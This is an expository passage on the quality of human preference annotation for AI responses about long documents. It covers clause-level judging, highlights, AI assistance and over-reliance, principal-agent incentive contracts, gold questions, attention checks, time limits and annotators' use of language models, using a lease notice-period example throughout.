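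Across the project, annotators spent 10 seconds to 5 minutes on each comparison, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70. A person can read about 1,200 words in five minutes, so annotators working at this pace would not have time to read a long document.

A guideline can also mislead annotators if the model that wrote it misread the context. Human checkers rated a sample of 500 guidelines 4.03 out of 5 on average, which is good but leaves room for errors. If a model overlooks the exception in a lease, annotators who follow its guideline may check for the wrong notice period.

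### Judging a long answer clause by clause

Another approach is to break a response into small units and have annotators check each one against the source. If they skip the end of a response, as PreferRead's annotators often did, they leave a judgment blank. *LongEval* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles. The stories averaged about 5,200 words and the articles about 3,100.

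In one study, researchers split summaries at punctuation and conjunctions into units that were often single clauses. Three freelancers marked whether each unit was faithful to the source, and a summary's score was the percentage of units marked faithful. The same summaries were also rated as a whole, as in 37 of the 44 earlier papers with human evaluations of long summaries.

The researchers converted every score to a 100-point scale and measured how much annotators differed on the same summary. The average standard deviation fell from 18.5 points to 6.8 for the stories and from 11.8 to 7.3 for the articles. For article summaries by models that were prevented from copying closely from the source, it fell only from 11.7 to 9.3.

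Some of this fall is a result of averaging. A story summary of 227 words has about 23 units if each is around ten words long. If annotators ignored the story and tossed a coin for every unit, the standard deviation of their scores would be

$$100 \times \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{23}} \approx 10$$

This is well below the 18.5 points for people who rated whole summaries, so a small spread in scores is poor evidence of careful reading. Krishna and colleagues' annotators clearly weren't guessing, since they identified planted errors with over 90% accuracy in a separate test, but the agreement figures alone could not show that.

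Clause-by-clause judging also needs to account for how much each clause matters. Suppose response A makes 20 claims and gets only the notice period wrong, while response B gets the notice period right but makes two trivial mistakes in 20 claims. A scores 95% and B 90%, although B is much more useful to the tenant. Krishna and colleagues weighted every unit equally and mention this as a limitation. Their method also checks only what a summary includes, so it cannot detect omissions.

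Annotators took a median of about 41 seconds per unit without highlighted source passages. At that rate, a 23-unit summary takes about 16 minutes, and a preference comparison has two responses to check. To reduce the work, the researchers tested scoring only a random half of the units. This produced rankings of summaries close to those from all the units, with a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 means identical order. But the standard deviation between annotators rose by 30% to 40%.

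Checking half of the units in a response doesn't halve the reading, because annotators still need to know the source. They may also miss the one claim that matters, such as a notice period. If three annotators each check an independently chosen random half of the response, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them checks that claim.

### Highlighted source passages

Krishna and colleagues also tested whether highlighting relevant sentences in the source helps annotators find evidence. They planted errors in 50 summary units by changing a name or reversing a statement, and mixed these with 50 unaltered units. Annotators checked the units with no highlights, highlights chosen by software, or highlights chosen by the researchers.

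| Highlights | Accuracy | Median time per unit | Median time for the first five units |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 41.4 seconds | 115.6 seconds |
| Chosen by software | 92% | 48.2 seconds | 84.6 seconds |
| Chosen by researchers | 92% | 40.4 seconds | 60.4 seconds |

Highlights sped up the first few judgments but made little difference afterward. The researchers suggest that annotators got to know the story as they worked and no longer needed highlights to guide them. Accuracy was also already at 93%, so highlights could do little to improve it. They might help more in ordinary preference annotation, where each comparison often comes with a new document.

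In a questionnaire, three of five annotators said the highlights were not enough without reading the whole source, and the other two said they were enough only sometimes, for the stories. One annotator had tried skimming first and decided that reading everything was easier. Highlights worked best for accurate summaries that closely followed the source's wording. When a claim was false, annotators had to search the rest of the document to be sure that nothing supported it.

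This is a serious weakness for checking AI responses, because annotators most need help with false claims. Highlights can also make a false claim look better supported than it is. In the lease example, software would probably highlight the general notice clause, which matches the wrong answer almost word for word. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling annotators to read the whole source and not rely on highlights alone.

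### Marking passages in the responses

CH-Wang and colleagues had annotators highlight the parts of each response they liked or disliked, tick reasons for each highlight, and then choose a response. The reasons they could tick for disliking a passage included that it misrepresented the source document. Highlighting encourages annotators to look closely at the responses, but they can mark a passage as wordy or confusing without consulting the document.

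The full procedure took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain choice, an increase of 9%. This is surprisingly small, since annotators marked about ten passages and ticked about 40 boxes per pair, which would be hard to do in 36 seconds. They may have done much of this while reading, or the marking may have replaced time they would otherwise have spent deliberating. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers collected the 419-second baseline, so the two groups or sets of items may also have differed. CH-Wang and colleagues cite Zaidan and colleagues' study as evidence that giving reasons adds little burden, but Kutlu and colleagues report that it doubled the time.

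Even if the 36-second figure is right, it doesn't show that annotators read the context better. At average speed, a person can read about 140 words in 36 seconds. Annotators were instructed to read the question and both responses carefully but to "briefly skim" the source document. The researchers did not measure how much of it anyone read.

A language model rewrote the passages annotators had marked as disliked, one at a time, and the researchers trained a model to prefer each improved version. Human judges rated this model's answers above those of a model trained on plain choices between responses, with Elo scores of 1,634 and 1,465. This result is also weak evidence of careful reading, because annotators' highlights can make a response clearer and better organized even if nobody has checked it against the source.

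### Help from an AI assistant

An assistant that can process the whole document could find the relevant passages for an annotator. But if it also gives a verdict and the annotator copies it, the human label adds no information beyond that verdict.

In a study by Bowman and colleagues, participants who could question a language model answered 77% of QuALITY questions correctly. The model alone got 59%, or 67% with the best prompting method the researchers tried, so participants did more than copy its answers. They asked the model for quotations and checked them against the story. When it paraphrased, they searched for distinctive words from its answer. This worked better for factual questions than for questions of interpretation, where the model more often invented things.

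Some participants still accepted false claims that sounded confident. They also had an advantage over ordinary annotators, because the page showed the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked. The model dates from 2022, and current models make far fewer mistakes on such questions. An annotator who finds an assistant right nearly every time has less reason to keep checking it.

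More recent experiments show that the kind of help people get affects whether they accept AI answers. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers using the source PDF alone, the PDF with retrieved passages, or the PDF with a language model's explanation. Compared with the PDF alone, explanations made people accept more answers and trust the AI more. Retrieved passages made them accept fewer, and they tended to reject answers they should have accepted. Passages may therefore protect against accepting AI answers uncritically, but they don't guarantee a correct judgment.

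*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports a similar trade-off in human fact-checking. Annotators who saw an assistant's verdict, evidence and reasoning did worse than people working without help on the items the assistant got wrong. Showing only search results avoided this harm but did not improve accuracy on other items, and the researchers suggest that annotators may have ignored the results. Presenting two opposing arguments also reduced over-reliance, but with no clear benefit when the assistant was right.

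In this made-up example, annotators working alone are right on 70% of all kinds of items. With an assistant's verdict and reasons, they are right on 90% of the items it gets right and 40% of those it gets wrong. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.4 = 0.85$$

Average accuracy has risen by 15 points, but the assistant alone would have scored 90%. On the items the assistant gets wrong, where an independent human judgment would be most valuable, annotators' accuracy has fallen from 70% to 40%. Majority voting among three independent annotators would widen this gap, with 78% of these items judged correctly without the assistant and 35% with it.

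Some people ask the AI first and then try to confirm its answer. *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026) describes 22 people who used AI tools to check articles containing data. Thirteen mainly let the AI make an initial assessment and then made the final decision themselves. On 79 verdicts, participants agreed with the researchers 76% of the time and the automatic checker did so 71% of the time, a difference of about four verdicts. Participants who were less comfortable with data were more willing to leave the decision to the AI.

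Annotators' attitudes to AI also affect how they treat its suggestions. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewed labels that an AI had assigned. Those with more negative views of AI changed more labels, including some correct ones, but were more accurate overall because they missed fewer errors. More than half of the annotators did not complete the attitude survey, so the pattern may not hold for everyone.

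A shared critique can make people agree without improving their judgment. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes a small trial in which four people rated a research paper from the same AI-written critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The researchers suggest that the critique may have pulled the ratings toward its own assessment (anchoring). Four people and one paper cannot establish this, but a developer who saw such agreement could mistake the critique's influence for a reliable consensus.

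When annotators see the AI's help may matter as much as the form it takes. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier research in which human–AI teams did worse when people saw the AI's answer and reasons before attempting the problem themselves. Some participants in their own study asked about facts and definitions first, to avoid being primed by a wrong answer. Annotators could record an initial choice before seeing a critique, so that developers could see which choices the critique changed.

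### One lease through two interfaces

Suppose a tenant uploads a 3,750-word lease and asks how much notice they must give to leave in June. One clause requires two months' notice, but a later exception reduces this to one month once the first year is over. The tenant's first year ended in May. Response A says two months and uses neat headings, while Response B says one month in a plain paragraph.

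On a plain interface, the annotator sees the question and both responses, with the lease behind a link. They have three minutes. They open the lease, search for "notice", find the two-month clause and choose A. In the reason box, they write that A is accurate and well organized. They used the lease, but the label is wrong because they never reached the exception.

A redesigned interface could take the annotator through six steps.

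| Step | Problem it targets | Related evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Read the question and lease while the responses are hidden | Text not seen | Lopez-Cardona and colleagues showed the prompt first but did not compare this with an ordinary page |
| State which notice rule applies in June, and why | Text not understood | Kittur and colleagues tested questions before ratings of Wikipedia articles, without random assignment |
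| Paste in every clause that affects the answer | Text not seen or not used | McDonnell and colleagues tested single quotations for judging web pages |
| Mark each claim in both responses as supported, contradicted or not found | Text not used | Krishna and colleagues tested yes-or-no judgments of clauses in summaries |
| Identify the most important claim and choose a response | Text not used | None of these studies tested this step |
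| Read an AI critique, then keep or change the choice and cite a clause | Text missed earlier | Bowman and colleagues offer indirect support for attempting the problem first |

The second and third steps would give this annotator two chances to notice the exception before seeing A's headings. The fifth step prevents a few minor mistakes in B from outweighing the wrong notice period in A. In the last step, an assistant could point out the exception if the annotator had still missed it, and the annotator could easily check the clause it cited.

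Judging one pair of responses this way would take about 27 minutes, nine times as long as on the plain interface. Reading the lease takes about 16 of those minutes. The fourth step adds about seven, if each response makes five claims and each claim takes 41 seconds, and the remaining four are an allowance for everything else. If the annotator judged five pairs about the same lease, the average would fall to about 14 minutes per pair.

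None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and some steps may be unnecessary. Researchers could find out which steps matter by removing one at a time and giving annotators leases with and without the exception. If annotators switched between A and B just as reliably without the claim-by-claim check, for example, dropping it would save seven minutes per pair.

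## Pay, checks and monitoring

Suppose a developer pays $5 for each comparison of two answers about a 3,750-word lease. An annotator who reads the lease before deciding takes about 20 minutes per comparison and earns $15 an hour, while one who skims it takes four minutes and earns $75 an hour. Both submit a choice between A and B, and the developer cannot tell which of them read the lease, so paying per item rewards speed. Hourly pay removes that reward but doesn't give annotators a reason to read carefully, and a quota of items per hour brings back the pressure to work fast.

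### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal (here the developer) pays an agent (the annotator) for effort it cannot observe, so the payment has to depend on some imperfect sign of effort. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, apply this theory to preference annotation. In their model, the annotator chooses a commitment level $\eta$ between 0 and 1, which is the share of comparisons they treat carefully. They label the rest by tossing a coin. The payoffs are

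$$\text{annotator: } G(w) - E(\eta) \qquad\qquad \text{developer: } \mu(\eta) - w$$

where $w$ is the pay, $G(w)$ is what the money is worth to the annotator, $E(\eta)$ is the cost of the effort, and $\mu(\eta)$ is the value of careful labels to the developer. A developer who could see $\eta$ would pay for the level that best balances quality against cost. Since it can't, it checks a sample of $n$ labels and bases the pay on the result.

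The paper compares two kinds of check. In the first, an expert labels the same comparison. In the second, the annotator unknowingly gets the same comparison twice. In both cases, the probability that the two labels match is

$$\frac{1 + c\,\eta}{2}$$

where $c$ measures how informative the check is. Suppose a careful annotator and an expert would each pick the same response 75% of the time. Their labels match 62.5% of the time, while a coin-tosser matches the expert 50% of the time, so $c$ is only 0.25. If a careful annotator repeats their own choice 95% of the time, $c$ is 0.9 and the difference is much easier to detect. Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 labels per annotator in three of four preference datasets, because many of the pairs are close calls. A company that could afford this, they point out, could hire the experts to annotate instead.

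They analyze two simple contracts. A binary contract pays a base amount plus a bonus for passing enough checks, while a linear contract's pay rises steadily with the share of checks passed. The developer's loss from not seeing $\eta$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ under the best binary contract and $1/n$ under the best linear one. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the loss to about 44% of its original size under the binary contract and to 25% under the linear one. They also prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

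The loss arises because the annotators in the model dislike risk. Even a careful annotator can miss a bonus through bad luck, so the developer has to pay extra to compensate. If annotators cared only about their average pay, a linear contract would eliminate the loss, however few labels the developer checked.

These results are theorems, which the researchers illustrate with simulations rather than trials with people. Three of their assumptions matter for long contexts. They assume that an annotator's commitment is the same for every comparison, whereas real annotators probably skim more when there is more to read. They also fix the number of comparisons, which leaves out the extra money a fast worker earns by completing more. The most important assumption is that careless labels are random.

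Showing annotators the same comparison twice can catch random clicking but miss the kind of skimming that biases labels. An annotator who always picks the response with neater headings would make the same choice both times and pass every check, while a careful annotator who finds two responses hard to separate would sometimes fail. An expert who has read the context would catch the skimming, at least on pairs where the better-looking response is wrong.

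*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that the $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$ rate also applies to bonuses based on a wider range of tests. In ordinary statistics, the chance of misjudging someone falls exponentially as the number of checks grows. It falls much more slowly here because annotators respond to the test. Once they are almost certain to pass, they can ease off until they are only slightly above the pass mark.

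### How many gold questions it takes

Suppose a careful annotator answers 90% of gold questions correctly and a skimmer answers 60% correctly. If the developer asks five questions and sets a pass mark of four, 8% of careful annotators fail and 34% of skimmers pass. To reduce both errors to about 5%, the number of questions needed is roughly

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645\left[\sqrt{a(1-a)} + \sqrt{s(1-s)}\right]}{a - s}\right)^2$$

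where $a$ is the careful annotator's accuracy, $s$ is the skimmer's, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution. The formula gives 19 questions. An exact calculation for 20 questions with a pass mark of 16 shows that 4% of careful annotators fail and 5% of skimmers pass.

Twenty gold questions are manageable when the items are short. But if each question came with its own 3,750-word document, a careful annotator would spend over five hours reading for the test. Asking several questions about one document would save time, but the answers would be less independent, because an annotator who skimmed the document would tend to get several wrong.

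The required number also depends heavily on how well skimmers do. The table shows the chance that a skimmer gets at least 16 out of 20 right for different kinds of gold question. A careful annotator who is 90% accurate on every kind passes 96% of the time.

| Appearance of the two responses | Skimmer's accuracy | Chance that a skimmer passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response almost always looks better | 90% | 96% |
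| Correct response usually looks better | 80% | 63% |
| Correct response looks better slightly more often | 60% | 5% |
| Appearance gives no clue | 50% | 0.6% |
| Wrong response usually looks better | 20% | Almost zero |

When skimmers are right 80% of the time, the developer needs about 130 questions to keep both error rates near 5%. When skimmers are right as often as careful annotators, no number of questions can separate the two groups, and skimmers would earn the same bonus for less work.

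A useful gold question must therefore depend on a detail in the context. Developers could randomly assign annotators one of the two versions of a lease that differ only in the notice period, so that those who ignore the lease are right only half the time on average. The detail shouldn't be too easy to find. If a search for "notice" leads straight to the answer, the question tests searching, and a correct answer is little evidence that the annotator would have noticed an exception elsewhere.

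### A trial of gold questions

Liu, Cai and colleagues argue that gold questions should have clear answers and look like ordinary items. They select these questions by running a reward model over the dataset and keeping the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they examined, the model's predictions matched the existing labels for more than 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

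The researchers tried this with 90 people on Prolific, who chose the safer of two responses. Each person judged nine pairs, two of which were checks, and could earn a bonus worth half the base payment for getting both checks right. For half of the participants, the checks were gold questions. The other half saw the same two pairs, but with a sentence added to the prompt telling them which response to select.

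Among people who saw gold questions, those who passed got 92.2% of the seven ordinary pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. Among people who saw the instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The researchers conclude that gold questions are better at identifying good annotators, but the two gaps differ by about four percentage points, or less than a third of a question per person. All participants could earn the bonus, so the trial can't show whether offering it made anyone more careful.

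For judgments that depend on context, a bigger problem is that annotators could answer the gold questions without reading the prompt. One prompt asked how to use social media to make an ex-partner feel bad. One response discouraged the idea and the other explained how to do it, so the safer one was obvious. Most of the ordinary pairs were like this too, so someone who never read a prompt could have done well on both the checks and the rest of the task.

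The instructed checks were better at testing whether people had looked at the prompt. In the published version, the added sentence told them to select the harmful response to the ex-partner question, which nobody would do without seeing the instruction. But this tested only whether they had noticed an instruction, not whether they had understood the request.

Choosing gold questions with a reward model could make this problem worse. Reward models often make little use of the prompt, so the pairs they score most confidently may well be those where the responses alone reveal the answer. If the model has also learned to favor length or formatting, some of its gold answers will just be the longer or more heavily formatted responses. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts screen the selected questions. Those experts should try answering with the context hidden and discard any question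 they still get right.

### How large a bonus has to be

A bonus makes careful reading worthwhile only if it is worth more than the time that skimming saves. Let $V$ be the value of that time, $g$ the share of comparisons that are gold questions, and $B$ the bonus for each correct gold answer. An annotator who cares only about average earnings will read carefully if

$$g\,B\,(a - s) \ge V$$

Skimming the lease saves an annotator 16 minutes, worth $4 at $15 an hour. If one comparison in ten is a gold question, and careful annotators get 90% of these right while skimmers get 60%, the bonus must be at least $133 per correct gold answer to offset that $4. For a 350-word item where skimming saves one minute, about $8 would be enough.

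A careful annotator would collect an average of $gaB$ in bonuses per comparison. At the smallest sufficient bonus, this equals

$$\frac{a}{a-s}\,V$$

or $12 for the lease, although 20 minutes of the annotator's time is worth only $5. Using more gold questions allows a smaller bonus for each but leaves this average unchanged. Better gold questions do reduce the cost. If the wrong response looks better and skimmers get only 20% right, the average falls to $5.14, which could replace the base pay almost exactly.

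Real annotators also want to keep their jobs, so the threat of losing future work can partly substitute for the bonus. They may also recognize gold questions, particularly if the developer reuses a small set, and could then read those carefully and skim the rest. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few tens of gold questions, and up to a hundred, partly to make such cheating harder.

### When bonuses improved crowd work

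Early field experiments gave little evidence that incentives improve the quality of crowd work. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that higher pay led Mechanical Turk workers to complete more tasks but not to do them better. In 2011, Shaw and colleagues compared fourteen incentive schemes and saw little difference in quality. *Volunteering Versus Work for Pay*, which compares volunteers with workers on several payment schemes, reports that financial incentives can speed up work but lower its quality.

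Experiments in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) help explain these results. In the first, 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers proofread articles of 500 to 700 words into which the researchers had inserted 20 spelling errors. Everyone earned $0.50, and some workers could earn another $1 by finding 75% of the errors that other workers found. Those offered the bonus caught 1.3 more errors on average than those with no bonus.

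Workers who received the extra $1 unconditionally also found 1.3 more errors, surprisingly, even though they had nothing further to gain. Ho and colleagues suggest that workers always fear rejection, which would lose them their pay and damage their approval rating, and that higher pay gives them more to lose. In support of this explanation, workers with no bonus found 1.5 fewer errors when they were told they would be paid if they found just one. The conditional bonus was still better value for the employer, at an average total of $0.97 per worker compared with $1.50 for the unconditional payment.

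The researchers describe this behavior with a variant of the principal-agent model in which a worker chooses quality $q$ to maximize

$$p\,\Pr(\text{base} \mid q) + b\,\Pr(\text{bonus} \mid q) - c(q)$$

Here $p$ is the base pay, $b$ is the bonus and $c(q)$ is the cost of effort. The probabilities are the worker's own beliefs about what the employer will accept. An annotator who believes that nobody checks whether they read the document has no financial reason to read it, whatever the rules are.

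A $0.05 bonus had little or no effect, while larger bonuses helped, with diminishing returns. This may be why Shaw and colleagues, who offered bonuses of $0.03 on a base of $0.30, saw so little change. The pass mark mattered less than the size of the bonus. Workers improved by similar amounts when they had to match 25% or 75% of what others found, although the 25% result was not statistically significant. Requiring 100% produced no significant improvement, perhaps because some workers gave up.

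Workers told to find "at least 5 typos" found 1.9 fewer than workers told to find 25% of the typos others found, although the two standards were nearly the same. Those given the percentage didn't know how many typos there were and may have aimed higher to be safe. This fits the theory that annotators who know the pass mark reduce their effort toward the minimum needed to meet it, and suggests not telling annotators the exact pass mark for gold questions.

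Bonuses also worked only for some tasks.

| Task | Did workers who took longer do better? | Effect of a $1 bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Yes, 0.42 more errors found per extra minute | 1.3 more errors found |
| Comparing 20 pairs of images | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers per extra minute | Significant improvement |
| Transcribing handwriting | No significant relationship | No significant improvement |
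| Transcribing accented speech | No significant relationship | No significant improvement |

Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help when more effort produces better work. Workers without a bonus transcribed 95% of the handwriting correctly, which left little room for improvement. They transcribed only 75% of the speech correctly, but were probably limited by how well they could understand the accents. Ho and colleagues recommend running a small pilot at fixed pay before offering a bonus, to see whether people who take longer do better work.

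Effort does improve judgments of answers about a long document, but perhaps only when annotators put in a lot of it. On QuALITY's questions, people with no time limit did far better than people given 45 seconds, but people given five minutes did not. If accuracy barely rises over the first few minutes, a bonus that persuades annotators to spend two more minutes on a long text may not improve their judgments.

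Two findings that Ho and colleagues cite are closer to preference annotation. In a 2011 experiment by Harris, performance bonuses increased both the accuracy of workers judging the relevance of resumes and the time they spent. Shaw and colleagues tested four schemes that tied pay to performance, and only a penalty for disagreeing with other workers had a significant effect. That penalty would be risky for preference labels, because it would fine annotators who read the context whenever most of their colleagues choose responses by appearance.

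### Attention checks and repeated comparisons

An attention check is typically an instruction to select a particular answer. Annotators who fail it were probably clicking without reading, but those who pass may have read only that instruction. Passing doesn't show whether they found a clause in a document or remembered an earlier turn of the conversation.

Checks can still lead researchers to discard a lot of data. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people recruited on Prolific compared pairs of responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which drew on personal information such as their habits and recent activities. The researchers removed 151 of the 972 judgments (16%) for reasons including failed attention checks, incomplete pairs of responses and other abnormal behavior. That left 821 judgments from 87 participants. The researchers don't break down the removals by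 reason, so the 16% isn't an estimate of how many judgments were careless.

Three days later, ten participants judged some of the same pairs again with their earlier answers hidden. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. They chose the same response 74% of the time when they had first rated it "much better", and 59% of the time when they had rated it "slightly better". With so few cases, that difference could be due to chance.

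The 68% is hard to interpret, as the matching formula from *How Humans Help LLMs* shows. Setting $(1 + c\,\eta)/2$ equal to 0.68 gives $c\,\eta = 0.36$. If participants had perfectly stable preferences, this would mean they judged only 36% of the pairs carefully and chose at random for the rest. But they could also have judged every pair carefully and matched just as often because their preferences were unstable. The truth could be anywhere in between, and the calculation is rough because participants could also declare a tie, which counted as a mismatch. In their main simulations, Liu, Wang and colleagues assumed that careful annotators repeat their choices 99% of the time, which looks far too optimistic for judgments like these.

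Missing context probably doesn't explain the inconsistency, since the participants had written the queries and knew the facts about themselves. They may still have skimmed the responses. Even among the 291 "much better" judgments that the researchers used to train and test their reward model, the strongest predictors of a preference were more headings and greater length, ahead of whether the personal information was relevant to the query. Surface features still predicted preferences after the researchers removed inattentive people and weak preferences, although some participants may have had good reasons to want longer, more structured answers.

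### Limits on judging time

Limiting how long people can take sometimes improves their judgments, even though it gives them less time to read. Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked workers on the CrowdFlower platform to judge whether documents were relevant to a search topic. They compared several kinds of time limit with no limit, and measured quality by agreement with editors' judgments. Time limits improved quality overall, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document.

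The time limit is too short for annotators to read most documents in full, but one passage is often enough to judge relevance. The limit may also have stopped them from leaving the page or working on several tasks at once.

A 30-second limit would be far too short for the lease, where the answer depends on an exception that takes time to find. A developer could instead set a minimum time by disabling the choice buttons for the first ten minutes, say. This would remove much of the financial gain from skimming, but annotators could spend the ten minutes on another task. A sensible limit of either kind depends on where the evidence is, and the developer could estimate it by timing people who answer context-dependent gold questions correctly.

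### Annotators who ask a language model

Annotators can also save time by giving the whole task to a language model. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had used crowd workers to collect written answers, 44 had at least once seen responses that they believed came from a language model. The paper cites earlier estimates that 30% to 40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and that 34% of Prolific participants admit to using them for open-ended questions. Nine of the surveyed researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

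All of these figures concern written answers. None of these studies measured how often preference annotators use language models, which would be harder to notice. Researchers who had seen language-model use cited an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion most often as signs of it. But a preference label is a single click with no writing style, and an annotator could wait a few minutes before submitting it so that the completion time looks normal.

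Existing precautions are weak. Of the 31 researchers who anticipated the problem and took steps against it, 21 warned workers not to use language models, 19 used attention checks and 10 disabled copying and pasting. Workers can easily ignore a warning, and Velutharambath and colleagues cite evidence that answers written by language models can pass standard quality checks. Disabling copy and paste makes it harder to move a long document into another program, but it would also stop annotators from pasting in the clauses that support their choice.

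Good gold questions could favor annotators who use a model. GPT-4o was far more accurate on QuALITY's questions than people with three minutes, so a bonus for correct answers would go mostly to annotators who used a model. On questions with a factual answer, their labels might be better than the ones they would have produced themselves, but the developer could have got the same labels directly from the model for much less money.

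Labels that annotators got from a language model would be worse where the deciding context is known only to the user. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, GPT-5.2 saw the query, the relevant personal information and both responses, but matched participants' clear preferences only 58% of the time. Always choosing the response without personal information would have matched 55%. When the researchers combined its verdicts from both orders of presentation, GPT-5.2 chose the personalized response in 67% of pairs, compared with 45% for the participants. If many annotators had handed those comparisons to GPT-5.2, a reward model trained on their labels would have learned to favor personalization much more than the users did.
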